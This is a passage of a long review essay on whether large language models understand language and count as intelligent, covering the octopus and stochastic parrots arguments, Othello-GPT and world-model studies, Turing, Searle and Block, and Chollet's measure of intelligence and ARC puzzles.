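Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues made a more systematic case for something like Lanier's second complaint in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025). They compare large models to older inventions instead of to intelligent agents. Writing, print and internet search let people use information that others have gathered. Markets and bureaucracies also reorganise it. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and a manufacturer on another continent buys less without needing to hear about the flood. The price is a "lossy" summary, useful even though nobody could reconstruct the flood from it. They argue that a language model is a lossy summary of an enormous body of writing, which people can use to rework that writing in new ways. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands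 of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers.

The models are still important under this comparison. Print helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. Central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability built up until the crisis of 2008. Farrell and colleagues expect similar trouble from language models. The models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, so they may make culture more uniform, and their owners may take most of the profit from other people's writing. Lanier wants to credit and pay individuals. Farrell and colleagues put more weight on institutions, citing libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banking.

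They also make a factual claim that Lanier's pragmatic argument avoids. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their models of it and set themselves new goals. They say large models are fundamentally different and that making them bigger won't change that. They allow that some future artificial system could do all of this, since human brains do, so they are arguing against only one route to AGI. Farrell and Shalizi still held this view in May 2026, when they called it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

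The comparison explains where a model's material comes from better than it explains what a model does once engineers connect it to tools. Current programming agents routinely run a program, read the error message, change the code and try again, which a library catalogue does not do. This is a modest form of perceiving and acting on a changing environment. Farrell and colleagues would do better to draw the line at setting new goals, because a person usually tells the agent what to do.

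Training by trial and check raises a further difficulty, especially for Lanier. Farrell and colleagues emphasise the people who rate a model's answers in later training, but reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs no such raters, and it can favour a solution that no contributor ever wrote. AlphaGo's most famous move was an early example, and language models have since proved mathematical results that were new to everyone. People still wrote the problems, the tests and the books from which the model first learned. Tracing a new proof back to its sources would therefore identify many people whose work it relied on, as it would for a human mathematician's proof, and perhaps some of them should be paid. But none of them would already have had the idea. Lanier's economic argument can still hold, but "mash-up" is a poor description of what the system produced.

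### Prophecy in essays by company heads

AI's promoters sometimes use religious or magical language themselves. Farrell and Shalizi quote the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Most company heads are more careful. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from the autumn of 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which is about 1,000 words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which is about ten times longer. He found the same four rhetorical moves in both:

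| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Disowning the role of prophet while playing it | Amodei dislikes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts doubled lifespans and an end to most cancers |
| Making the outcome seem inevitable | Altman describes a path from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked" |
| Admitting risks without changing the forecast | Altman mentions lost jobs, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter |
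| Making the company seem indispensable without mentioning its business | "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, and neither essay mentions revenue or competitors |

Barkett objects that private companies, which answer to investors and not to voters, have acquired the authority to define the future. He does not say that Altman and Amodei are wrong about it. Their accounts make choices by particular companies and investors look like the next stage of history, so a reader may not notice that anyone could have chosen differently. Barkett wants public forums in which companies would have to acknowledge their interests and argue for them.

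Barkett accepts that the aim of reassuring investors and regulators partly explains the essays, but he argues that two rivals with such different styles would not have converged so closely unless something about their position led them to. Two essays are weak evidence for this, and Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may account for some of the similarity. He has no company in a different position to compare them with, and he did not study whether the essays persuaded anyone.

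Barkett's reading of the first move is the least convincing. He says that a real hedge would narrow the claims that follow it, and that Amodei's does not. But he also says that Amodei makes a real attempt to set bounds by listing five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. Amodei's main guess is that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, though he is open to a much higher figure. If both modesty and boldness count as a prophet's techniques, it is hard to see how Amodei could have written about the future without sounding like a prophet.

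### Who gains from the forecast

Barkett's analysis is a subtler version of the argument that people in the industry say whatever makes them money. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, told KQED that AI hype works through the fear of missing out, with managers worrying that competitors will overtake them and teachers worrying that they are failing to prepare their students. Hanna and Emily Bender wrote a book about this, *The AI Con* (2025). According to a critical essay in The Philosophical Salon, the book's thesis is that the whole AI industry is a fraud by big technology companies, which sell a product that does not do what they promise.

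Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that even warnings about AI can be good for business, because insiders who say their products might wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is maximally important and needs unprecedented investment. He thinks this distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Others on the left disagree. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation two days earlier, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

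A speaker's motive does affect how much we should learn from what they say. Suppose, to use invented figures, that you think there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within ten years, and a company head then predicts it. If he would be 90 percent likely to predict AGI if it were coming and 80 percent likely if it weren't, your estimate should rise only to about 22 percent. If he would be only 30 percent likely to predict it when it wasn't coming, your estimate should rise to about 43 percent. So a strong motive can make a forecast nearly worthless as testimony, but it doesn't push your estimate below 20 percent, and it has no bearing on evidence that other people can check.

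The commercial explanation also fits some people badly. MIRI had no AI product to sell in 2014, and it expected human-level AI later than most leading researchers did. It did need donations, though, and Lanier complained in Tablet that much of the technology world's charity had gone to such groups. Other people repeat industry claims without having any stake in them. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* describes a report by Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of big business, which warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years. The key source for that number was ChatGPT, which his staff had asked to analyse job descriptions. That is a much better reason to doubt the number than speculation about anyone's motives. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that even protesters can reinforce corporate hype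 if they treat "AI" as a single agent.

In March 2026 the journalist Jesse Singal turned the argument from motives against the critics in *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, a response to a podcast interview with Bender and Hanna. Bender had suggested that the host, Robert Wright, consult a librarian instead of using AI to get a first idea of why Rome fell. Singal thought this was silly. He uses Anthropic's Claude to comment on his drafts, and says that for $20 a month it gives generally incisive feedback on 1,200 words in about four seconds. He says it also made him a presentation and a simple application that he would otherwise have paid for. He compared doubters to someone who hears about cars for the first time and says that only a transport expert could judge whether they will matter.

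In a follow-up, *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Singal accused Bender and Hanna of letting their moral outrage about AI colour their assessment of its usefulness. He admitted that he had done much the same when, annoyed by Bender's suggestion, he caricatured the work of librarians, and he apologised to them. His case against Bender and Hanna is weaker because he had not read *The AI Con* and relied on the interview and somebody else's review. He also acknowledged that they had conceded AI was good at some tasks. His own experience is better evidence of AI's usefulness than his diagnosis of their feelings, but he is a veteran writer who can tell good edits from bad. He thought that a beginner who trusted Claude with the same work might get disastrous results.

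Bender had already answered a similar accusation of "denialism" from Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company. In the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she wrote that opponents of AI are actively refusing its promoters' premise, and are neither afraid nor under-informed. The editor who writes Digital Liturgies, and who admits to economic and aesthetic biases against AI, gives a clearer version of this reply. Telling him how powerful the models are, he says, is like praising the efficiency of a Glock to someone lamenting violence. His reply is a fair answer to anyone who treats usefulness as a reason to welcome AI, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is useless.

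The writer Freddie deBoer disputed Singal's expectations. He asked whether it was denialism to point out that company heads' short-term predictions keep failing, that hallucinations may rule out the most critical uses, or that small practical problems have often wrecked forecasts about new technology. He added that the internet never brought the productivity growth people had expected. These objections don't bear on Singal's experience with his drafts, but they count against concluding from it that AI will "eat a lot of jobs".

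Osita Nwanevu, another writer, objected to Singal's view that whether a model "thinks" is irrelevant to its effect on society. He said that asking whether a system can really think is partly asking whether it can be a doctor or only a tool for doctors. Singal asked which definition of thinking he had in mind, and Nwanevu said he had no specific one, which was why he thought the philosophical debates mattered. Singal replied that the economic effects depend on how many tasks a system can do as well as a paid person. The two views are closer than they sound, because a doctor has to deal with cases that nobody anticipated. If real understanding is what makes that possible, then whether a model has it should affect how far we trust it beyond the tasks it has been tested on.

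## Whether a system trained on text can understand it

In pretraining, a language model sees the word "coconut" only among other words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of such training could teach a system what "coconut", or any other word, means. Much of Emily Bender's case against the vocabulary of AI rests on this argument, which she wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. It goes roughly like this:

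1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not give a learner enough information to work out the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding means working out i from e. The intent is about something outside language, such as a window in the room when a guest says "Open the window!", but it can also be about something abstract, like a bank account, or imaginary. They define a language model strictly, as a system trained only to predict strings of text.

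They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A says. Then he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

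O handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. He replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself, as ELIZA's users did. Later an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O can't help. The bear eats A before she notices the deception; otherwise O would fail the test.

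In his Chinese room argument, the philosopher John Searle grants that the machine answers perfectly but denies that it understands its answers. Bender and Koller's claim was riskier because they expected O's answers to go wrong eventually. People keep thinking of new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. To test a real model in O's place, they gave GPT-2 the bear problem. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They argued that this task was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM".

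That prediction failed the same year, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text but could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. Defenders of the argument can still say that arithmetic needed less understanding than anyone thought. Bender and Koller said something similar about translation. They wrote that if systems that had never seen a translated sentence learned to translate well, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but perhaps accurate translation does not require understanding. Critics can always reply this way, but each time they do, they concede that machines can do more without understanding.

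### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claims

The argument became a slogan the following year, when Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. ("Stochastic" means random.) They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". They also wrote that its output is not grounded in "any model of the world". This claim goes further than the octopus story and is easier to test, because researchers can look for a model of the world inside a language model.

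Most of the paper is about the harms of language models rather than whether they understand text. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for a good design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They argue that text from the English-speaking web overrepresents white supremacist and misogynistic views, and that companies collect more of it than anyone could document. They worry that extremists will fill recruitment forums with generated text, and that people will be able to extract private information from models. They also describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

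Hardly any of this critique depends on whether models understand language. A system that understood every word of its training data could still use a great deal of electricity and repeat the prejudices in that data. Lin points out that "stochastic parrot" began as shorthand for this broad critique and became a general theory of language models only when people separated it from that critique. When Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" in December 2022, people took him to be referring to the paper's claim that language models don't understand text.

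### Meaning as a word's place among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the first premise. They read the octopus story as assuming that a word gets its meaning from reference, its connection to the objects it stands for. But people can think about an aphid-sized accordion, though none exist. And a country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or sell them entirely online, and we would still recognise them as stamps. We know what "postage stamp" means because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. When credit cards became a way to pay, we immediately knew that we could buy stamps with them.

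On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Text is full of evidence about these relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text learned much about which colours are close to each other. In related work, language models given a few examples of words paired with actual colours could match the rest. This suggests that the octopus might need to see only a few objects before he could connect much of his vocabulary to the world.

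Piantadosi and Hill are less successful against what Bender and Koller actually wrote. Bender and Koller's theory allows communicative intents about imaginary things, so the aphid's accordion is not a counterexample to it. Relations between words also seem unlikely to be the whole of meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some interaction with the world, so that someone can say "this is a cat" when there is a cat. Piantadosi and Hill accept much of this. They treat reference as one aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, and think that the most human-like understanding may require a body of experience like ours. They claim that text gives a model part of what we call meaning, which seems right.

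According to Van Duijn and colleagues, Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that models can also refer to things without seeing them, by inheriting reference from the people who wrote their training text. A student who has only read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can still refer to him, because she belongs to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing might refer to Peano in much the same way. But the student presumably means to talk about the same man as everyone else, and Bender and Koller dispute whether a model means anything. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

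### Training that includes more than text

The second premise was true of GPT-2 but is false of most of the systems people argue about today. Bender and Koller had already written that if text comes with "grounding data" such as photographs, a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend.

Bender and Koller had made the point with two further thought experiments. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what any program does, and then has to run a program. In the other, it trains on English text and a separate set of photographs, and then has to answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agreed that both tests were unfair, but wanted readers to notice what was missing from the training data.

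Developers have since supplied much of this grounding. Current models train on images together with text. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, an automatic check runs and grades the programs a model writes, which connects a program's form to what it does. Bender and Koller had conceded that GitHub's code contains unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, and that a learner equipped to recognise them would have partial grounding. By their own definitions, then, their argument does not apply to a current programming agent, at least for code.

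The grounding covers only some subjects, though. A model that has run a million programs has never pulled on a rope, and most of its information about ropes comes from what people wrote. So it still matters whether text alone can reveal the structure of whatever produced it.

Bender and Koller call the islanders' messages a "projection" of their intents into linguistic form, and think reconstructing the intents from the messages alone is hopeless. Piantadosi and Hill also call text a projection, a low-dimensional one of human thought, but reply that the original can sometimes be recovered from a projection. For example, physicists worked out gravity partly from the movements of the moon, and mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a complicated system from a record of a single changing quantity.

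Bender and Koller's best evidence on this point comes from children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and English-learning babies can pick up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from a recording. This shows that children need other people to learn a language, but it is weak evidence about a network that reads more text than a thousand people could in their lifetimes. Van Duijn and colleagues report Ellie Pavlick's view that the way to settle the matter is to study what is inside the models, which is easiest in a world small enough to know completely.

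### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. On each move, a player must place a disc that traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs elsewhere on the board. A written record of a game gives only the squares where players moved, so a reader has to work out the colours.

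Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on such records. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the game starts with discs on the other four). Nobody gave the model the rules or told it that there was a board. One version learned from championship games, of which the researchers had about 140,000. Another learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

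On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time and the championship version's 5.17 percent, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy. To check that the model had not simply memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and retrained the model. Its error rate was 0.02 percent on a test that included those games.

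They then looked for the board. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For each square, the probe had to say whether it was empty, black or white. A powerful probe might do the work of reconstructing the board itself, so Li and colleagues ran the same probes on a network with random, untrained numbers. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong, at the layer of the network where it did best:

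| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random (the control) | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

On the random network, the better probe was hardly more accurate than the simple one, but it read the trained network's board almost perfectly. The simple probe failed partly because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, found that a linear probe works well if it is trained to classify them as the current player's or the opponent's.

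A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. To test whether this was true of the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different board, for example with the disc on E6 black instead of white, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network was using the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal in the altered position. In 1,000 positions from possible games, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Its predictions from before the change, scored against the altered position, would have contained 2.68. The method worked just as well in 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), which the network can't have learned from examples.

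This is strong evidence against the third premise, at least as a general principle. The training data contained only form, and the model still recovered the hidden state of the board behind them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy, without labelled examples. But Othello is a very favourable case, because its world has 64 squares and fixed rules, and every token in the training data depends on them. Ordinary writing is tied much more loosely to what it describes, and writers make mistakes.

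### Street maps and orbits

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Yann LeCun wants to build AI around world models instead of word prediction. Othello-GPT seems to have a world model, but the economists and computer scientists who ran the experiments described next suspected that the usual tests make it too easy to conclude that a system has one.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game like Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, without any information about the discs on the board. They propose a stricter test, in which a model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and different continuations after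 two that lead to different positions.

They applied this to Manhattan, which in their data has 4,580 intersections. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, wrote out routes as lists of compass directions, and trained language models on them. The models seemed to know the city. Nearly all of their next turns were legal, a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. The stricter tests gave a different picture:

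| Training routes | Treats two routes to the same place alike | Detects real differences between places | Completes a valid trip when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes, with street lengths randomly altered | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that the best of these models implied and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The problem also showed up in navigation, where replacing only one turn in a hundred with a detour cut the shortest-route model's success rate from 99 to 69 percent.

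They also tested Li's two Othello models. The one trained on random games passed and handled detours almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed. The original finding therefore holds up for the model Li and colleagues studied most closely. The difference seems to lie in the data, since random play includes all kinds of legal moves, while experts and taxi drivers avoid most of the moves or turns open to them. Most human writing is purposeful too, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from Othello-GPT to chatbots. GPT-4 could solve all of their small seating puzzles, but when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it treated them alike only 21 percent of the time.

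A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model had learned a law of physics. The researchers trained it on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Kepler's laws also predict orbits, but Newton's law explains them by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and it applies to much else besides. To see whether the model had learned something like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. For one group of solar systems, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. Each of the other groups produced a different and equally absurd formula.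 The same search found Newton's law when the researchers gave it the true masses and positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring points were as unrelated as two random words. The model never fully learned which bins were close together, and without distances it could not find a law that depends on them. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to keep errors from building up. The model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it represented Newton's forces.

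So the failure was not a limit on what prediction can teach. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, which must have helped them choose the changes. Vafa's main point also still holds. A system can make excellent predictions using Newton's model, Kepler's, or a collection of tricks, and you can't tell from the predictions which one it uses.

### Inside a large language model

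The experiments described so far used small networks and artificial data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal pattern associated with Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the pattern for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found that it planned ahead when writing poems, choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it.

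This is the same kind of intervention as the Othello one, but in a model that works with ordinary language. It makes it hard to maintain that generated text never draws on any model of the world. But the pattern for Texas is better evidence for Piantadosi and Hill's kind of meaning than for Bender and Koller's. It shows that the model combines facts about Dallas, Texas and Austin in the right way, but a critic can still ask what connects any of them to the actual place. One successful swap also doesn't show that the model's picture of American geography would pass the tests that the map of Manhattan failed. The researchers thought that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would require an overwhelmingly large diagram, and they could check only small pieces of it.

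Some philosophers think no discovery of this sort could matter. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that to mean something is to take on a commitment, which others can challenge you to justify and hold you responsible for if you can't. In his view, models do not stand in that relation to anyone, so only the human in a conversation with one means anything. He discusses experiments in which Anthropic's Jack Lindsey inserted known concepts into a model's activations and found that it could sometimes, but unreliably, report them. Fenoglio holds that these results are facts about causes and have no bearing on whether a report counts as a commitment. He says his criterion is designed so that no behaviour could meet it, but he leaves open whether future institutions might give machines the standing to make commitments.

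That is a reasonable account of who is responsible for what a chatbot says, but it is much less useful for deciding when to rely on one. A hospital could accept it, keep a doctor responsible for each diagnosis, and still need to know whether its model will recognise the same illness in two differently worded sets of notes.

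## Whether performance is enough to establish intelligence

People usually judge others' intelligence by what they say and do, without examining how their brains work. In February 2026, Nature published a commentary arguing that we should judge language models the same way, and that by this standard the best of them already have human-level general intelligence. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include computer science and linguistics. The claim is about current models, so someone could accept it without making any forecast. Much of the disagreement about it comes from people meaning different things by "intelligence".

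### Breadth and depth

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They then look for breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think they can rely on clear cases. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that people have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator, however well it calculates, does not.

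Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What it takes | The best models in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Reached |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people manage it |

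They don't require a system to be perfect, master every field or work the way a brain does, because they think that would demand more of machines than of people. For similar reasons, they reject the objection that models invent facts, since people also have false memories and assert them confidently. They also reject the objections that models have no bodies and mostly wait for instructions. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. The Oracle of Delphi could have been intelligent even if it only ever answered questions.

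In a Daily Nous discussion of the commentary, philosophers found these answers too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but calls it "anthropocentric bias" to expect a system to do the cognitive tasks that involve movement. Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and set his own goals. He thought it at least plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, in which case the Oracle doesn't have it. Another reader observed that a professor can usually say which parts of a subject she knows less well, whereas a model's errors are much harder to predict.

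Story's objection seems right, but the commentary could drop the definition and keep the claim that models have broad and deep abilities, which its evidence supports quite well. It would then be a mistake to call those abilities AGI, and *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the commentary for slipping from one term to the other. People who make plans around AGI often expect it to do most of the work that people do, but a system could have everything in the first two tiers and still be unable to run a small office for a month.

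### A machine built to pass the test

The following week, Salvaggio (2026) replied in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the commentary's evidence is circular. When Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation, no machine could hold one. Engineers have since built systems specifically to produce language that looks like the product of thought. Salvaggio argues that we can't use the same signs both to build a system and to decide whether it thinks.

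The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related argument on Daily Nous. A glance is normally enough to identify a piece of fruit in a grocery store, but not if you learn that a lot of people have been making things that look like fruit. When a person writes a good essay, we also know that a human brain produced it, and this is part of our evidence that the writer is intelligent. So Maudlin argues that it is not biased to ask for more evidence from a computer.

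That is a good answer to the charge of double standards, but some abilities can be tested by more than appearances. Salvaggio himself says that a machine that behaves "as if" it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, because code either runs or doesn't. The same is true of a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. He also overstates his case when he says that engineers designed language models to deceive people who judge by behaviour. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards a correct answer even if it sounds nothing like a person. His argument works best where the only test is how the words strike a reader, as when a chatbot consoles a lonely person.

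Salvaggio blames the mistake on functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind or intelligence depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. But what a system does can include its internal steps, so a functionalist can reject behaviourism, the view that only outward behaviour counts. Three older arguments help show why the difference matters.

### Turing, Searle and Block

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, so in 1950 he proposed a game instead. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He also noted that we can't observe anyone else's thoughts directly, so we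 politely assume that everybody thinks. Chen and colleagues' demand for equal treatment comes from that remark.

A machine has now done far better than Turing predicted. In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges talked to a person and a model at the same time and had to say which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when the experimenters had told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Without the role, GPT-4.5 scored 36 percent. ELIZA, which has a few dozen keywords, scored 23 percent. So the test partly measures acting, and a judge's opinion after five minutes is little evidence of whether either program could learn chemistry.

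John Searle attacked the idea behind Turing's imitation game in 1980. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers look perfect to a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than the man does, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

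The usual response, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor. The system as a whole, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. But a defender of the systems reply can say that there are now two systems in one head, and that we can't learn what the second one understands by asking the English speaker. This seems enough to block Searle's conclusion, but it gives no positive reason to think that the second system understands anything, so the argument doesn't settle whether it does.

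Ned Block's 1981 argument is a stronger objection to behaviourism. Suppose programmers write down a sensible reply to every message a judge could open with, then to every message that could come next, and so on for an hour of conversation. Their machine looks up the conversation so far in this table and prints the stored reply. It would pass any hour-long test without working anything out, and all the intelligence in its answers would belong to the programmers. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His argument allows that a machine with better internal processing might be intelligent.

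Nobody could build the table, because there are about 10²⁹⁵ ways for a judge to type just 200 characters on a 30-key keyboard, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin, who used the same example on Daily Nous, says this is beside the point, because if an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour, then right behaviour can't be what intelligence *is*.

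Maudlin is correct about the definition, but the size of the table matters a great deal when we judge a real system. GPT-3 had about 175 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store a reply to every conversation. A model that answers new questions well must therefore compute its answers by a much more compact method, and experiments like the one that swapped Texas for California inside a Claude model reveal parts of that method. He also says that language models *prove* that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be smaller than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he set out to show.

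### Intelligence as the ability to learn

Chen and colleagues also considered the objection that models need vastly more examples than children do. They replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good a player as one who took a year. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, treats skill as a product of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, two equally good players could differ in intelligence.

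Chollet thinks we confuse skill with intelligence because in people they go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that could be applied to many other things. A chess program may instead have got its skill from its programmers or from millions of practice games. Chollet argues that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill for a system that can't cope with anything new.

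His formula puts this into symbols. Slightly simplified, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The sum runs over every course of training C that would bring the system up to the required skill at a task.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | How much we value skill at the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving it |
| p(C) | The probability that the system gets this particular course of training |
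| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how far a solution has to go beyond what worked in training |
| P | Priors: how much of the solution the system started with |
| E | Experience: how much relevant new information it received while learning |

Chollet measures the last three by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If the system already contains enough of it that only 800 bits remain to be written, P is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If 600 bits would remain even after adding the simplest program that handles all the training examples, GD is 0.6. Suppose also that two learners start out the same and both come to solve the task. The quick one needs experience of 0.2, while the slow one needs everything repeated several times and so needs 1.0. With everything else equal, the quick learner scores 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the slow one 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.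 A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, because the task would require no generalisation from it.

Nobody can use the formula to grade a real system exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for research and said that other definitions may also be valid. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. That doubt seems reasonable, since an elderly judge who learns slowly but decides hard cases wisely is not obviously less intelligent than a quick student.

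### ARC, from 2019 to 2026

To make the idea testable, Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw its partner, including choosing the right size.

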